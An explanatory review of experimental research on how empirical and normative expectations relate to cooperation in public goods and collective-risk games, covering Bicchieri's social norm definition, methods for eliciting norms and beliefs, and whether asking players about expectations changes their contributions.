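# Empirical and Normative Expectations as Drivers of Cooperation in Repeated Social Dilemmas

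## What are empirical and normative expectations, and what is a repeated social dilemma?

In a social dilemma, each person gains by holding back, but everyone does better if all cooperate. Standard examples are paying taxes, limiting carbon emissions and doing one's share of a team's work. Experimental economists and social psychologists study these situations by having volunteers play small games for real money, often over many rounds. Many of them also ask players what they expect the others to do, which is their empirical expectation, and what they think the others believe one ought to do, which is their normative expectation. Players with high expectations tend to cooperate more, but it is harder to establish how far the expectations cause the cooperation.

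### The public goods game and two relatives

Most of this research uses the public goods game. Kölle and Quercia (2021), in *The Influence of Empirical and Normative Expectations on Cooperation*, ran a version with convenient numbers. Four players receive 20 tokens each. Each decides how many to keep and how many to put into a shared pot. The experimenter doubles whatever is in the pot and splits it equally among all four, including anyone who put in nothing. A player who contributes *c* tokens therefore earns

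20 − *c* + (2 × the sum of all four contributions) / 4.

If all four contribute everything, the pot holds 80 tokens, the experimenter doubles it to 160, and each player ends up with 40. If nobody contributes, each ends up with the 20 they started with. Suppose three players contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing. The pot holds 60, the experimenter doubles it to 120, and each player receives 30. The free rider also has the 20 he kept, so he ends up with 50, while the contributors have only 30.

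A player who puts a token in the pot gets half a token back. He loses the other half no matter what the other three players do, so a player who cares only about his own earnings contributes nothing. But each of the other players also gets half a token, so the group receives two tokens for every one contributed. For this to be a dilemma, the multiplier must be larger than one, or the group would gain nothing from contributions, and smaller than the number of players, or a contributor would lose nothing.

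The prisoner's dilemma is the same problem for two players with two choices, cooperate or defect. In *The Rules We Live By*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006) uses payoffs of 3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 4 for a lone defector whose partner gets 0. Defecting earns one unit more whichever choice the partner makes. Players cannot partly cooperate, for example by contributing 8 tokens out of 20, so a player's expectation about a partner is just how likely the player thinks the partner is to cooperate.

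In a collective-risk dilemma, the group has to reach a target. In *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms*, Szekely, Lipari and colleagues (2021) put players in groups of six and gave each player 100 points per round. If the group contributed at least 300 points, everyone kept the points they had not contributed. If it fell short, the players lost all their earnings for that round with a probability of 0.9 in one condition and 0.6 in the other.

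Unlike in the public goods game, even a selfish player can earn more by contributing, if her points bring the group to the 300-point target. Suppose the other five players have given 250 points between them. A sixth player who gives 50 keeps 50 for certain. If she gives nothing, she has a one in ten chance of keeping her 100 points at the high risk, which is worth 10 points on average, or a four in ten chance at the low risk, which is worth 40. She earns more by keeping everything if the others have already given 300, or if they have given less than 200, because then even her whole endowment cannot close the gap.

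### Repetition and matching

In a one-shot game, players decide once. Kölle and Quercia chose this design because it removes one reason to contribute, the hope that contributing now will get others to contribute later.

A finitely repeated game has a known number of rounds. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, had groups play ten rounds of a public goods game, and Szekely and colleagues had players make one decision a day for 28 days. In theory, selfish players contribute nothing in the last round of a public goods game, because contributing can no longer influence anyone. If they all know this about each other, they also contribute nothing in the round before, since nothing they do then can change the last one, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. This argument requires everyone to be sure that everyone else is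 rational and selfish. Without that certainty, as Bicchieri points out, even a selfish player may want to cooperate for a while.

In an indefinitely repeated game, the players do not know which round will be the last, so they cannot reason backward from it. For instance, the game might continue after each round with a probability of 90 per cent, which gives ten rounds on average.

Besides the number of rounds, the experimenter decides who plays with whom. Under partner matching, the same group stays together for every round, as in the ten-round game of Mutzner and colleagues, where one of the four members was a computer program. Under stranger matching, the experimenter forms new groups each round. Perfect-stranger matching is a stricter version which guarantees that nobody meets the same person twice.

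How players are matched changes whom their expectations are about. In a fixed group, a player predicts the contributions of three particular people, whose total she has watched rise or fall. Szekely and colleagues were interested in norms among strangers, so they reshuffled the groups every day, and players did not know each other's identities. Players could therefore only form beliefs about people in general, or at least about people in that pool. Reshuffling also makes it hard for a player to win over particular group members by contributing, because most of them will be in other groups the next day.

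### Four beliefs that are easy to confuse

Two other beliefs often come up alongside empirical and normative expectations. A personal normative belief is what the player herself thinks one ought to do, whatever others think. A second-order empirical belief is what she thinks the others predict she will do. In the four-player game, she can answer all four questions with a number between 0 and 20, which is partly why they are so easy to mix up. The last column gives an imaginary player's answers.

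| Belief | Sample question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical expectation | How many tokens will the other three contribute on average? | 8 |
| Normative expectation | How many tokens do the other three think one ought to contribute? | 20 |
| Personal normative belief | How many tokens do you yourself think one ought to contribute? | 15 |
| Second-order empirical belief | How many tokens do the other three predict that you will contribute? | 12 |

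Her beliefs are consistent with each other. She thinks the others say everyone should contribute the full amount but won't do it themselves, she personally considers 15 tokens enough, and she suspects the others think she is somewhat more generous than they are.

A person's empirical expectations about others may differ from what she would do herself. Bicchieri cites interviews from the early 1970s in which every landlord questioned in Oregon was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of other landlords were. Normative expectations can also differ from personal normative beliefs. In Bicchieri's example, many women in a community may not think that one ought to wear a veil, but each may believe that most others think so, and interpret their veils as a sign of religious conviction. Everyone then complies with a rule that few support. Social psychologists call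 this pluralistic ignorance, and a researcher who asked only about personal beliefs, or only about normative expectations, would miss it.

There is some reason to ask about personal beliefs separately for contributions to a public good, too. *Personal norms in the online public good game* reports an online experiment in which the personal norm was the main driver of decisions among both high and low contributors. The four questions also differ in whether a researcher can check the answers. She can compare a prediction with actual contributions, and a guess about others' opinions with the opinions they report, but she has no benchmark for a player's own view of what is right.

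### Bicchieri's definition of a social norm

The two expectations owe much of their prominence to Bicchieri's definition of a social norm, which is based on them. The definition involves a behavioural rule, a type of situation in which people's interests partly conflict and partly coincide, and a population. Suppose the rule is "contribute all 20 tokens", the situation is the four-player game, and the population is the students of one university. The rule is a social norm among these students if enough of them meet two conditions, the second of which contains further conditions.

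The first is contingency, which means the student knows that the rule exists and applies to this type of situation. A norm of returning favours may not apply when the favour was a bribe, and a student who firmly believes in doing her share of the housework may not think the same rule covers a game with tokens.

The second condition is a conditional preference: the student prefers to follow the rule only if she holds certain beliefs. Bicchieri contrasts this with wearing a coat in Pittsburgh in winter. People there expect each other to wear coats, but those expectations don't affect anyone's choice, because the cold is reason enough. Moral rules differ from social norms in a similar way, at least in principle, because someone who thinks killing is wrong will refrain whether or not others do. By this standard, a student who would contribute 20 tokens whatever the others did or thought is not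 following a social norm.

One belief this preference requires is the empirical expectation that enough other people follow the rule. How many is enough varies from person to person. One student may want all three of her companions to contribute, while another is content with two.

The other required belief is the normative expectation, which has two variants. In the plain one, the student believes that enough people think she has an obligation to follow the rule. Prudential advice does not count. For example, we think people ought to drive on the same side of the road as everyone else, but mainly because they will otherwise get hurt. For some people, believing that others hold them to an obligation is enough, because they find the demand legitimate.

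Others must also believe that those who expect them to conform *prefer* them to conform, and may reward or punish them accordingly. This variant, normative expectations with sanctions, requires only the belief that sanctions are possible. In an anonymous game with no opportunity to punish or reward, a student of this type has little reason to contribute, even if she would feel bound by the same rule among her housemates. Szekely and colleagues do not separate the two variants and include possible sanctions in their definition of normative expectations.

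Bicchieri also distinguishes between a norm that exists and a norm that people follow. A norm exists if enough people have the conditional preference, and they follow it only if enough of them also believe that the conditions hold. A norm of full contribution could therefore exist among students who all contribute nothing, because each expects the others to contribute nothing. A researcher cannot detect this from contributions alone, so there is good reason to ask about beliefs. But the two questions about beliefs do not measure the conditional preference itself. A player can expect the others to contribute, believe that they think she ought to, and still be tempted to keep her tokens. To learn whether she has the preference, a researcher has to find out what she would do if her expectations were different.

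Psychologists use a related pair of terms. In *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) distinguished descriptive norms, what most people do, from injunctive norms, what most people approve or disapprove of. In their view, descriptive norms influence people by suggesting what is sensible, and injunctive norms through the promise of social sanctions. They noted that the two are easy to confuse because people often do what others approve of. In a parking garage where they had scattered litter, 41 per cent of visitors dropped a handbill on the floor, compared with 11 per cent when the garage was clean, although disapproval of littering was presumably about the same in both cases.

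An empirical expectation is roughly a belief about the descriptive norm, and a normative expectation is roughly a belief about the injunctive norm. The match is imperfect, mostly because Bicchieri uses "descriptive norm" more narrowly. She means a rule that people want to follow if others do and that serves their own interest, like a fashion or walking on one side of the pavement. If most players contribute 8 tokens, Cialdini and colleagues could call that the descriptive norm of the game, but Bicchieri could not, because contributing costs the player money and is not merely a matter of coordination. She also would not call widespread approval of contributing a social norm unless enough people were prepared to act on it under the right conditions.

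### Two meanings of "what others expect of me"

Bicchieri notes that the word "expects" in the plain variant of the normative condition can mean two things. I may believe that people predict I will follow a rule because I always have, or I may believe that they think I have an obligation to follow it. She reserves "normative expectation" for the second meaning. Bicchieri and Sontuoso (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Accounts of Social Norms*, avoid the ambiguity by including the word "ought" in the condition.

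Empirical and normative expectations can differ widely in practice. If a player contributes nothing for five rounds in a fixed group whose members can see each other's contributions, the others may predict that he will contribute 0 in the next round but think he should contribute 20. If he were then asked "What do the others expect of you?", he could truthfully answer either 0 or 20.

The two beliefs may also motivate people differently. Bicchieri and Sontuoso draw on a theory of guilt in which a player dislikes leaving others with less than they initially expected to earn. If the others expected him to contribute 20 tokens and he contributes none, each of them earns 10 less than expected. If they expected him to contribute nothing, he disappoints nobody and, on this theory, has nothing to feel guilty about, even though he still falls just as far short of what they think he ought to contribute.

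Experimenters do not always distinguish between the two meanings. Mutzner and colleagues describe their normative question in three ways. The first is how much others thought one should contribute, which is a normative expectation. The second is what players "thought they were expected to contribute", which could equally be a second-order empirical belief. The third, in their list of instruments, is "what one should contribute", which doesn't mention other people and would be a personal normative belief. Kölle and Quercia's question was less ambiguous. They asked people who were not playing to rate how appropriate each possible contribution was, and explained that an appropriate choice was one most people would call "correct" or "moral".

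The answers also differed considerably. In the ten-round game, where players had 100 tokens, the median empirical expectation was 40.8 and the median answer to the normative question was 45.6, a gap of about five per cent of the endowment. Kölle and Quercia's participants expected an average contribution of about 10 tokens out of 20 and rated contributing all 20 as the most appropriate, a gap of half the endowment. The wording may partly explain this, since people who read the normative question as one about predictions would answer with something close to actual behaviour. The first group also answered after ten rounds of playing together, while the second consisted of outsiders who rated every possible contribution separately and on average found even 10 tokens appropriate. Any of these differences could have widened or narrowed the gap.

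## How do researchers ask players what they expect?

Researchers measuring expectations must choose how to word their questions, what form the answers take, whom to ask, and when and how often to ask. In most experiments they also pay for accurate answers, which is easier to arrange for predictions of behaviour than for normative expectations.

### Wording

In *Assessing the effects of pandemic risk on cooperation and social norms*, Vriens, Szekely and colleagues (2024) repeated the 28-round collective-risk game with new players during the Covid-19 pandemic. They asked each player separately how much "one ought to" contribute, how much she thought the others in the group "actually contribute", and how much she thought the others "think that one ought to" contribute.

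The evaluative word in the question also matters. Charness, Dimant and colleagues (2025) point out in *Experimental methods*, their review of norm measurement, that some researchers ask what is "fair", others what people "should do", and others what is "appropriate". If some members of a group are richer than others, a respondent may know of two rules: everyone gives the same amount, or people give according to their means. The word "fair" may make her think of only one of them.

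Answers also depend on how the researcher describes the decision. In *Norm shifts under the strategy method*, Columbus and Böhm (2021) studied a prisoner's dilemma in which each of two players has €10 and can transfer any part of it to the other, and the experimenter doubles whatever is transferred. Giving half fit the norm better than matching the partner's transfer when players chose without knowing that transfer, but matching fit better when they used the strategy method, stating in advance what they would give for each possible transfer by the partner. A researcher who measures the norm for one format and applies it to choices in the other would therefore use the wrong norm, even though the payoffs are identical.

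Finally, researchers have to specify in the question who "the others" are. Charness and colleagues cite studies in which Democrats and Republicans answered in terms of their own party's norms only if the experimenter had drawn attention to party membership.

### One number or a whole distribution

The simplest method is to ask each player for a single number, such as the average amount she expects the others to contribute. She can answer in seconds, and researchers can compare her answer directly with her own contribution. But a player who answers "10 tokens out of 20" may be confident that everyone will give 10, or she may expect half of the others to give 20 and the rest nothing. If the rule is to contribute all 20, she expects nobody to follow it in the first case and half of the others to follow it in the second. In Bicchieri's theory, that difference could determine whether she follows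 the rule herself.

Columbus and Böhm asked for an interval instead. Their players named the lowest and highest transfer they expected from the partner, on a scale from €0 to €10. If the actual transfer fell inside the interval, the payment was

€10 × (1 − width / 10),

and otherwise it was nothing. An interval from 2 to 5 is three euros wide, so it pays €7 if it contains the transfer. Widening it to five euros reduces the payment to €5, which is worth doing on average only if it raises the chance of being right by at least two fifths, for example from 50 to 70 per cent. A cautious player can choose a wider interval without breaking the rule, so the method works for people who dislike risk. The players' intervals were on average 5.38 euros wide, more than half the scale. Their average midpoint of 4.51 would have looked like a much firmer prediction if the researchers had asked for one number.

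A researcher can also ask for the full distribution. In a method that Charness and colleagues review, respondents receive ten points and spread them over the possible contributions in a public goods game, from 0 to 4 tokens, placing more points on the contributions they think more likely. Szekely and colleagues also asked for distributions, to detect groups in which players held conflicting norms. Asking for a distribution requires more work from respondents and makes the payment harder to explain to them.

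### Players or spectators

Kölle and Quercia had 64 students play and asked 179 others, who did not play, about empirical and normative expectations. They asked non-players partly because players have a motive to deceive themselves. Someone who wants to keep her tokens may convince herself that the others will keep theirs and use that prediction as an excuse. Another reason was that predictions can influence a player's choice without any norm. For instance, someone who dislikes unequal earnings will want to contribute if the others do, whatever anyone thinks she ought to do.

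When researchers ask spectators instead of players, they don't learn what each player expected. In their analysis of norms, Kölle and Quercia assigned every player the same appropriateness rating for each contribution, the average of the spectators' ratings. Researchers can use such ratings to test whether players tend to choose the contributions that outsiders approve of, but not whether the players with the highest normative expectations contribute the most. For predictions of behaviour, Kölle and Quercia asked both the spectators and the players, who reported what they expected from their own group. In a repeated game, spectators also haven't experienced the earlier rounds, so they could not know, for example, that a particular group had just lost its most generous member.

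It is unclear whether the two kinds of respondent differ. Most of the evidence comes from the dictator game, in which one person divides a sum of money between herself and a stranger who has no say. Charness and colleagues cite one experiment in which people who had just played this game rated its possible divisions much like people who had only read about it, and another in which participants with experience of the game reported different norms from those without it.

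### Before or after, once or every round

A player who answers after deciding may adjust her answer to justify the decision. If she answers first, the question may make her think harder about the norm than she otherwise would, and she may contribute accordingly. Vriens and colleagues randomized the order, so that the questions came before the decision half of the time. Both biases can still occur, but neither affects all the data, and researchers can compare the two orders.

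Asking players only once saves time, but their answers depend on when the researcher asks. In the first round, players can only report expectations they brought with them. After the last round, as in the ten-round game of Mutzner and colleagues, their answers reflect what they have just seen, so the researcher cannot tell whether expectations fell before or after contributions did. Daily questions like those of Szekely and colleagues show when each belief changed, but players may tire of them.

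More paid questions also give players more opportunities to hedge. A player who contributes all 20 tokens could predict that the others will contribute nothing, so that she earns something from the prediction if they don't contribute. Researchers can discourage this by paying for only one decision or answer, drawn at random. Columbus and Böhm held separate lotteries that paid one participant in 25 for a game decision and a further one in 50 for a prediction.

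### Paying for accurate predictions

Kölle and Quercia offered each spectator a prize of €2 for predicting the players' average contribution. The chance of winning it, in per cent, was

100 − 5 × (guess − actual average)².

The players contributed 9.59 tokens on average. The spectators' average guess was 10.31, which is off by 0.72. Five times the square of 0.72 is about 2.6, so a spectator who guessed 10.31 had about a 97 per cent chance of winning the prize. A guess of 12 is off by 2.41, which lowers the chance to about 71 per cent. Guesses above 14.06 or below 5.12 had no chance, so the 5 per cent of spectators who expected everyone to contribute everything could not win.

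Squaring the error gives respondents a reason to report the average of what they consider possible. Suppose a spectator thinks the players contributed either 8 or 12 tokens on average, and finds both equally likely. If she guesses 10, she will be off by two tokens in either case and has an 80 per cent chance of the prize. If she guesses 8, she will either be exactly right, with a 100 per cent chance, or be off by four tokens, with a 20 per cent chance, which gives her a 60 per cent chance overall.

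This reasoning fails for someone who is very unsure, because the chance of winning cannot fall below zero. A spectator who finds 4 and 16 equally likely would have no chance of winning if she guessed 10, which is six tokens away from both. She would do better to guess 4 or 16 and win half the time. The rule also gives people little reason to refine a guess that is already close, since an error of one token lowers the chance of winning by five percentage points and earnings by ten cents on average.

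Researchers can reward better guesses with a higher chance of winning a prize, rather than with more money, because people differ in how much they dislike risk. If there is only one prize, everyone who wants it prefers a higher chance of getting it, so spectators should give the same answer whether they are cautious or adventurous.

Dislike of risk does distort answers under the quadratic scoring rule, which researchers have used for the distributions of ten points. In the version that Charness and colleagues describe, a respondent earns, in dollars,

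0.5 + *p* − 0.5 × (the sum of the squares of all the shares),

where *p* is the share of her points that she placed on the answer that turns out to be correct. If she puts all ten points on one contribution, she gets $1 if it is correct and nothing if it is not. If she splits them equally between two contributions, she gets 75 cents if either is correct. Now suppose she thinks that one contribution has a 70 per cent chance of being correct and another has a 30 per cent chance. An honest split of seven points and three points pays 91 cents or 51 cents, which is 79 cents on average. But she can have 75 cents for certain by placing five points on each. A cautious respondent may prefer that, and the researcher will think she is less sure than she is.

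### Matching the most common rating

These rules work for questions about what people ought to do only if the researcher has something to compare the answers with. In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, Krupka and Weber (2013) compared participants' answers with each other. The 199 participants read about a dictator game that they never played and rated each possible division as very socially inappropriate, somewhat inappropriate, somewhat appropriate or very appropriate. The experimenter then drew one division at random, and each participant whose rating for it was the most common one in the session earned an extra $5 or $10, depending on the location.

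A rater who wants the money should give the rating she expects most others to give, even if her own opinion differs. Any rating would pay as long as most people chose it, so raters need something that stands out to all of them, which game theorists call a focal point. Krupka and Weber expected a shared norm to serve as that focal point. The ratings therefore measure a norm if people broadly agree on which actions are appropriate and rely on that agreement to match each other. The scale has no "neutral" option because raters might all have chosen it simply for being in the middle.

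The method gives a rating for every action. Krupka and Weber convert the ratings to numbers from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate) and average them for each action. In one version of their game, one player starts with $10 and can give some to the other. In the "bully" version, both start with $5 and the first player can give or take money. An equal split was the most appropriate choice in both versions. But keeping $8 and leaving the other player $2 had an average rating of −0.44 when the first player gave $2 and −0.67 when she took $3. Asking only for the most appropriate action would have missed this difference. Kölle and Quercia used the same method for the public goods game, with six rating categories and a €10 payment for a match.

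However, the method cannot reveal pluralistic ignorance. If all raters wrongly believe that the others demand full contributions, they will all rate contributing half as inappropriate and earn the payment for matching ratings.

### Stating an opinion and guessing the opinions of others

The two-step method in *Do the right thing* (Bicchieri and Xiao, 2009) can reveal such mistakes. Participants first read about a dictator game and answered yes or no when asked whether the dictator should split the money approximately equally. They were not paid for this answer. They then guessed how many participants had said yes, and earned money if they were right.

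The first step measures personal normative beliefs and the second measures normative expectations. In the second step, people guess answers that have already been given, unlike raters who try to match one another. If 80 out of 100 people say that contributing half is enough, but on average they guess that only 30 said so, the researcher has found pluralistic ignorance.

However, a yes-or-no question about one action does not reveal whether people would find another action equally acceptable, or how bad it would be to fall slightly short. Later researchers have asked about several actions or replaced yes and no with a four-point scale. Charness and colleagues also warn of false positives. Respondents who have to name one right amount will name one even if nobody objects to any contribution, and the researcher may mistake a popular answer for a norm. People who have just stated their own opinion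 may also overestimate how many others share it.

The unpaid first step has attracted the most criticism, because people may give the answer that makes them look good. Suppose 60 out of 100 students really think one ought to contribute everything, but 90 say so. The measure of personal beliefs is then wrong. In the second step, a guesser who thinks 60 students hold this view, and doesn't suspect anyone of pretending, will guess 60. She loses the payment, but the researcher records her expectation accurately. A guesser who correctly anticipates the pretending will answer 90, because she is paid for predicting what people said, not what they believe.

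Aycinena, Bogliacino and Kimbrough (2024), in *Measuring norms*, tested for this bias in a dictator game and found a small effect that was not statistically significant. Their exploratory results suggest that the bias is more of a threat when guessers know that people had reasons to misreport in the first step. Researchers who study tax evasion or the treatment of women therefore have more cause for concern than those who run anonymous games about tokens, which probably give people little reason to misreport.

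### Conflicting norms behind one average

Krupka and Weber's data show how an average rating can mislead. Giving away all $10 in the standard dictator game had an average rating of 0.18, which looks like mild approval. But 43 per cent of the raters called it very appropriate and 26 per cent very inappropriate. Only 18 per cent chose "somewhat appropriate", the rating closest to the average. By contrast, 83 per cent rated an equal split very appropriate.

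Even with the full spread of ratings, a researcher cannot tell why raters disagree. They may follow different norms, or they may all believe in a single norm but be unsure what it is. Equally high ratings for two actions are also ambiguous, since one norm may permit both or two norms may each permit one. A yes-or-no question about an equal split leaves the same ambiguity, because the people who say no may have different rules in mind. This matters for public goods games, because one survey that Charness and colleagues cite found that outsiders held well-defined but conflicting views about fair contributions.

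In one recently developed method, respondents draw a separate profile of ratings for each norm they think exists in a population, then estimate how many people out of 100 would endorse each profile. They earn more if their answers resemble those of other respondents. On average, respondents drew four or five profiles, even for the dictator game.

Another method keeps the matching game of Krupka and Weber but gives each rater 100 tokens to spread over the four ratings of an action. She earns 20 cents for each token she puts on the rating that receives the most tokens overall. Charness and colleagues recommend this method for measuring uncertainty about a norm. But because each token on the winning rating earns the same amount, a rater who does not mind risk should put all 100 on the rating she thinks most likely to win, even if she is only slightly more confident in it. A spread of tokens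 may therefore reflect caution as well as uncertainty.

### Tests of focal answers, self-interest and misunderstanding

Because the matching method pays raters for any agreement, they might coordinate on something unrelated to the norm. In *The Coordinating Power of Social Norms* (2020), Fallucchi and Nosenzo tested this by attaching smiling and frowning faces to the possible ratings. They report that the method is robust as long as people have clear normative expectations. They saw some distortion where the norm was unclear, but Charness and colleagues report that it did not reappear in a second study.

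Fallucchi, Fromell and Nosenzo (2026), in *Incentivizing social norm elicitation*, put the distraction in the story itself. Participants rated a doctor who ignores a beggar, and the story included an article stating that ignoring beggars is considered "very socially appropriate". If people use this phrase to match each other's answers, those paid for matching should rate the doctor more favourably. Across 1,105 participants, the average rating was 0.29 with payment and 0.28 without it.

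The same researchers also tested whether raters' own interests influence their answers. Participants copied out strings of letters and numbers and learned that they had done either better or worse than someone else. They then rated how appropriate it would be to give a bonus to the better performer. Without payment for matching, the average rating was 0.71 among those who stood to gain and 0.63 among those who stood to lose. With payment, both groups averaged 0.67.

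This is the best reason so far to pay for normative answers, particularly when respondents are players with money at stake. But the gap was small, and it appeared only in the last 1,020 unpaid participants, not in the first 484. Earlier experiments mostly found that payment made no difference, but their raters usually had nothing to gain from a particular answer. In another test, Fallucchi and colleagues showed male participants a photograph of a male or female researcher before they rated behaviour on which men and women seemed to hold different norms. The photograph had no significant effect, even without payment.

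Many raters do not understand the matching task. In *Measuring social norm variation across contexts*, Huffman, Kohno and colleagues (2025) compared five ways of measuring norms in a study of 751 people. Almost half of those in the Krupka-Weber versions failed a question about how to answer, compared with fewer than one in ten of those who gave their own assessment. In the paid version, raters are asked whether they believe an action is appropriate but are paid for matching other people's answers, so the confusion is understandable.

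The paid matching seems to have little effect on the results. Huffman and colleagues obtained almost the same ratings as Krupka and Weber had more than ten years earlier. *On the robustness of social norm elicitation* (König-Kersting, 2024) reports experiments with more than 1,200 participants in which making the paid matching more or less prominent did not change the ratings. König-Kersting's 2021 working paper adds that people gave sensible answers whether or not they had understood the task.

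This robustness could also arise if some participants misunderstand the question. In a dictator game, most people's own view is close to what they think others believe, so someone who mistakenly reports her own opinion will give much the same rating as someone who follows the instructions. The confusion would distort ratings more when people's own views differ from what they think others believe, which is when researchers most need to distinguish the two.

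Huffman and colleagues also used their ratings to predict the choices of 106 students in the two dictator games. The unpaid assessments predicted best, though only very slightly better than the paid Krupka-Weber ratings. These assessments were not purely personal, because the instructions defined an appropriate action as one that most people would agree is correct or ethical. They also showed a larger difference between giving and taking, about 0.43 points compared with 0.22 in the paid Krupka-Weber version. Huffman and colleagues suspect that raters become less sensitive to such details when they have to guess what others will guess.

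Charness and colleagues cite another comparison, in which the Krupka-Weber ratings predicted behaviour better than the two-step method did. Both comparisons used the dictator game, as do most tests of these methods. A dictator does not need to predict what anyone else will do, so neither comparison shows which measure would best predict contributions to a public good.

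## Does being asked change how people play?

Researchers ask players about their expectations to help explain their choices, but the questions may change those choices. A player who has to predict the others' contributions in every round probably thinks more about the game than one who only enters her own contribution, and may decide differently. If so, her choices are a poor guide to how people play when they aren't asked about their expectations.

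The direction of the change would depend on what the question makes her think about. While working out what the others will do, she may notice that she earns the most by keeping all her tokens, whatever they do, and so she may contribute less. Or she may pay more attention to what she expects from them. If she likes to match their contributions, she will then give more if she is optimistic and less if she is pessimistic. A question about what one ought to contribute could remind her of a standard she would otherwise have ignored. And once she has answered "15 tokens", she may be reluctant to contribute 3, because she wants to act consistently even if nobody else sees the answer.

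To find out whether any of this happens, researchers need to run the same game with and without the questions.

### Predicting what others will contribute

In a public goods game, Croson (2000, *Thinking like a game theorist*) found that players who had to state their beliefs about others' contributions contributed less than players who did not. This fits the idea that predicting others' choices makes players think through the incentives, since in theory selfish players contribute nothing.

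In a similar experiment, however, Wilcox and Feltovich (2000) found that the questions did not lower contributions (*Thinking Like a Game Theorist: Comment*). They looked for an explanation in the small differences between the two designs but found none that completely satisfied them. They concluded that it may be hard to predict when such questions will affect play.

Gächter and Renner (2010), in *The effects of (incentivized) belief elicitation in public goods experiments*, found a change in the opposite direction. In their finitely repeated game, some players earned money for accurate predictions, some made predictions without payment, and some made none. Those who were paid for accuracy tended to contribute more than the other two groups. Asking for predictions without paying for them did not raise contributions.

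Engel and Kurschilgen (2015), in *The Jurisdiction of the Man Within*, also found no effect on contributions from asking players for unpaid predictions. Players who predicted the others' average contribution in each of 30 rounds contributed 35 per cent of their tokens, the same as players who were never asked.

Paying people for accurate predictions does not explain Croson's result. If payment made people more calculating, Gächter and Renner should have seen contributions fall when they paid, but contributions rose.

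Hedging is not a good explanation either. If players had contributed more because they could insure themselves with pessimistic predictions, the paid predictions should have been less accurate than the unpaid ones. Gächter and Renner found they were more accurate. Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues tested for hedging directly in *Belief elicitation in experiments* (2010) and concluded that hedging is not a major problem unless the opportunity for it is very prominent.

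A more promising explanation is that the questions make players rely more on their expectations. Gächter and Renner found that contributions rose slightly more steeply with players' predictions when accurate predictions earned money. Being asked could therefore raise contributions among players who expect 15 tokens from the others and lower them among players who expect 2. This is difficult to check, because researchers do not know what the players in the control group expected.

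The effect of asking may also depend on the payoffs. In a repeated game with two strategies per player, Rutström and Wilcox (2008) found that asking about beliefs changed play only in one role, where the payoffs from the player's two strategies were strongly asymmetric. Small differences in payoffs between experiments could therefore determine whether asking has any effect.

Some of the disagreement could also be due to chance. Members of a fixed group influence each other, so four players who stay together for the whole game provide only one independent observation. Engel and Kurschilgen had 228 participants but only 10 to 12 groups in each condition. With so few groups, a researcher can easily miss a moderate effect or find one where there is none.

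### Stating what one ought to contribute

Engel and Kurschilgen mainly wanted to know how the questions themselves affected play. Their players stayed in the same groups of four and received 20 tokens per round, and each token in the pot paid 0.4 tokens to every member. In four of the five conditions, players answered one question after choosing a contribution and before seeing what the others had given that round. They earned nothing for the answer and knew that no other participant would see it.

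| What players had to state | Kind of belief | Average contribution, as a share of tokens | Round from which the average stayed below 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 35% | 5 |
| What the others contribute on average | Empirical expectation | 35% | 4 |
| What the others think the player contributes | Second-order empirical belief | 45% | 15 |
| What every member should contribute | Personal normative belief | 48% | 23 |
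| The minimum that should generally be expected from every member | Personal normative belief | 55% | 24 |

Engel and Kurschilgen call the answers to the last two questions normative expectations, but both questions are about the player's own view of what is right. No player had to say what the others think one ought to do. The experiment is therefore evidence about reminding people of their own standards.

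Their explanation is that people use uncertainty about what is right as an excuse to contribute less. In their model, a player feels bad about contributing less than her own standard, and each token she falls short lowers her utility by *s* × *ω*. The weight *ω* is how much she cares about her self-image, and *s*, between 0 and 1, is how clear the right choice is to her. She gets back 0.4 of each token she contributes, so she loses 0.6. If we ignore any concern for what the others earn, she contributes up to her standard when *s* × *ω* is greater than 0.6 and nothing when it is smaller.

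Suppose her standard is 12 tokens and *ω* is 1. If *s* is 0.5, she contributes nothing. If the question makes her think about what is right and raises *s* to 0.7, she contributes 12, although her standard and her concern for her self-image have not changed.

The model also explains why asking about the minimum might work better than asking about the ideal. A player can tell herself that nobody in a group like hers lives up to an ideal. She has less excuse for missing a minimum, because she has just said that it should be expected of everyone. The median ideal was 20 tokens in every round, yet the players who stated it contributed less than half of that on average. But players also avoided being held to the minimum by lowering it, and the median they stated fell from 10 tokens at the start to 0 by the end.

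The five averages were in the order that Engel and Kurschilgen had predicted, which supports their explanation, but the statistical evidence is weaker. When they compared group averages, the difference between the minimum question and no question had a p-value of 0.043, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise about four times in a hundred if the question had no effect. They made several such comparisons, so one such result could easily be a coincidence. In their main regression, the other three questions had no significant effect.

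The timing is also odd because, by their estimates, players who had to state a minimum already contributed significantly more in the first round, before they had answered anything. They had read about the question in the instructions, which may have been enough to raise their contributions, but these groups may also have happened to contain more cooperative people.

An earlier experiment pointed in the same direction. In *The Coevolution of Behavior and Normative Expectations* (2013), Engel and Kurschilgen studied a public goods game with and without sanctions and reported that cooperation rose substantially as behaviour and normative expectations developed together. In *How Norms Guide Behavior in an Uncertain World* (2013), Kurschilgen explains that they also varied whether they asked about normative expectations. He attributes the considerably higher contributions to players' willingness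 to follow the norms around them.

The later evidence is less encouraging. In *The Fragility of a Nudge* (2020), Engel and Kurschilgen treated the stated ideal or minimum as a goal players set for themselves. In the first study, contributions again rose when players thought about the minimum. They then ran two more studies with only a minimal change in wording. According to a project summary from the Swiss university UniDistance, the effect did not reliably replicate, and it was too weak to influence groups that were already fairly cooperative.

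Cooperative groups have less room to improve, so their lack of response is not very surprising. The failure after such a small change in wording is more of a problem. Either the first result was partly luck, or the effect depends on the exact words, which makes it hard to know which other experiments it applies to. Luck seems quite plausible because the 2015 experiment had so few groups.

Stating what is right can even make people more selfish. In one experiment in *Mis-Nudging Morality* (2022), 82 students listened to an unpleasant noise for about five minutes and then took their own pay from a bowl containing $10 in quarters. They knew the pay for a shorter version of the task was 25 cents. On average, those who first wrote down how much they should be paid wrote $3.65 and took $2.35, while those who went straight to the bowl took $1.03.

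Of 200 online participants who read a description of the procedure, about 75 per cent wrongly expected the written statement to hold people back. People seem to find it easy to inflate an amount while it is hypothetical, and then to use the inflated amount as a reference point. A player who writes that 5 tokens are enough might likewise feel entitled to give only 5. But the result may not carry over to public goods games, because taking pay from a bowl is not a social dilemma and players in those games tend to name high ideals.

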